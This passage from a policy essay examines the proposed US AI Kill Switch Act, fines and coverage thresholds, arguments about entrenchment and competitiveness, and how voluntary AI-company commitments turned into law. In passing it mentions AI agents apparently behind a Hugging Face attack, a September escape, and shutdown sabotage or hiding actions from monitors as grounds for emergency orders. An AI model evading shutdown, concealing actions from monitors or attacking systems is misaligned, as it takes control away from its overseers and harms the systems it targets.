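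### A federal power to shut down a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

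Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after certain incidents. These include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first restrict access to the system or reduce its computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could then inspect its sites and records.

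A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, or about $110 million a day, the fine would take nearly a fifth of its revenue for as long as it refused. That is a far stronger incentive to comply than the penalties under SB 53.

However, the bill might not cover some of the systems that prompted it. It applies to technology that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, earns the company at least $500 million a year and is offered to outside users. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* notes that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. That model presumably earned nothing. A court might treat it as part of a larger product, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering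 models that companies use only internally.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, because OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. But a developer could use its own shutdown system without waiting for an order. An automatic system might have ended the training run that continued, according to California, after the September escape.

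Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. Any minimum standard could have this effect. But competition without a minimum has not reliably kept standards high, as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows.

### The charge of entrenchment

Some companies, as well as their critics, support regulation. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, two industry groups, backed the June draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, opposed its limits on state law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that both large AI developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, goes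 further and wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

When large companies ask for regulation, smaller ones suspect them of trying to keep out competitors. Rules can have that effect because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a law costs every covered developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 2% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends 0.05%.

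The American proposals reduce this problem by applying most of their duties only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so a start-up would pay little or nothing to comply. The argument that rules entrench the largest developers is therefore more convincing for a company just above the threshold, and for rules that those developers write themselves. Lawmakers could phase in the more expensive duties as a company grows, but a small developer with a dangerous model would then face fewer checks.

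### Would one country's rules hand the lead to another?

Opponents of strict rules often argue that a country that regulates its AI developers will lose its lead to rivals that do not. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, made a version of this argument for the June draft, saying that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" with fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. That is a reasonable warning about licensing, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers wait for a licence.

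How much a rule shortens a developer's lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. A rule that holds every model for a month before release would cut its lead in released products to seven months, but the lead would not shrink further because the developer could work on the next model in the meantime. A rule that slowed research by 10% would shorten the lead by 1.2 months every year, leaving two months after five years. Reports and audits should reduce the lead less than either rule, unless they take many researchers away from their work.

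The United States can also protect its lead through export controls, which limit the supply of the advanced chips rivals need to train and run large models. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. A government worried about China's progress could probably achieve more by refusing such sales than by not requiring American companies to report incidents.

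The competitiveness objection is also weaker because most leading developers are in the United States or China. An American law alone would cover many of them, and an agreement between the two governments would cover most. Governments with large markets can also require foreign developers to follow their rules in order to sell there, as the EU does. This works less well if a developer can do without those customers, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1.

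Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them, and a government cannot recall a foreign model once people have copied its weights. A strict law on American developers makes the most difference while open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and that lag may not last. If computing costs keep falling at the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10 million in two years, well below the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold. National rules may therefore only delay the danger, and governments would need to use that time to strengthen their defences or reach an international agreement.

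Safety measures can also help a country compete, because a serious accident could destroy public trust or lead to a sudden ban. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. The competitiveness objection is strongest against a long halt by one country and much weaker against duties to disclose risks, secure models and report incidents.

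### Do promises lead to law or forestall it?

People who favour starting with soft measures expect voluntary commitments to become law. Companies try out a precaution, legislators see that it is practical, and a law then extends it to companies that never volunteered. If they are right, laws will copy earlier commitments, companies will not strongly resist duties they already fulfil, and those duties will become stricter as practice improves.

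Sceptics think companies make promises to forestall legislation. If so, companies would make promises when legislation is likely, oppose laws that would make those promises binding, and weaken the promises once legislation is no longer likely.

The history of safety frameworks supports the maturation account. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. Analysts cited by Hendrix say the June 2026 federal draft appears to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The table traces the history of safety frameworks and three other precautions.

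| Precaution | Company promise | State law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California, 2025 | FRONTIER Act |
| Tell the government about dangers | White House pledges, 2023 | California, 2025 | FRONTIER Act |
| Hire an outside auditor | White House Accord, 2026 | Illinois, 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
| Hold back a model if its risks are too high | Seoul, 2024 | None | AI Kill Switch Act, but only after an incident |

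No American state has written into law the promise to hold back a dangerous model. New York removed a similar rule from its bill, and Anthropic replaced its own promise to pause. American legislators have mainly adopted disclosure duties, which cost companies relatively little. This suggests that a voluntary measure becomes law more easily when it does not threaten a company's main business.

For audits, by contrast, a law came before the voluntary commitment. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 after industry opposed it. Illinois then passed one, and in September 2026 six large companies promised to hire outside auditors. The companies may have changed their position because of the prospect of more state laws or because of that summer's break-ins.

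The timing of the White House Accord fits the sceptics' account. The companies signed it eleven days after Governor Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend stricter laws, and the administration they signed it with was trying to limit such laws. But the Accord allows that its steps may later become law, and it did not stop legislators. Seven weeks later Trahan proposed her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act, and California had just published its recommendations. The Democrats had won Congress in the meantime, so it is hard to tell whether the Accord would otherwise have slowed the federal bill.

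Some promises weakened after political pressure eased. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, seven months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and three months after President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order. Growing competition explains the change equally well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but SB 53 was already in force by then, so a fading threat of regulation is less likely to explain that change.

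Congress passed no law on frontier AI in the three years after companies made their 2023 pledges, but it might well have passed none even without the pledges. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled on guardrails for technology.

The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards that the law relied on were late. This is the clearest case of a soft measure delaying binding rules, although companies' voluntary commitments did not cause the delay.

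American companies' intentions will be easier to judge under the new Congress. The Accord's first deadlines will have passed by the end of January 2027. If the signatories then support a law requiring the same measures of every large developer, the maturation account will look stronger. If they cite the Accord as a reason not to legislate, the sceptics will have much better evidence than they have now.
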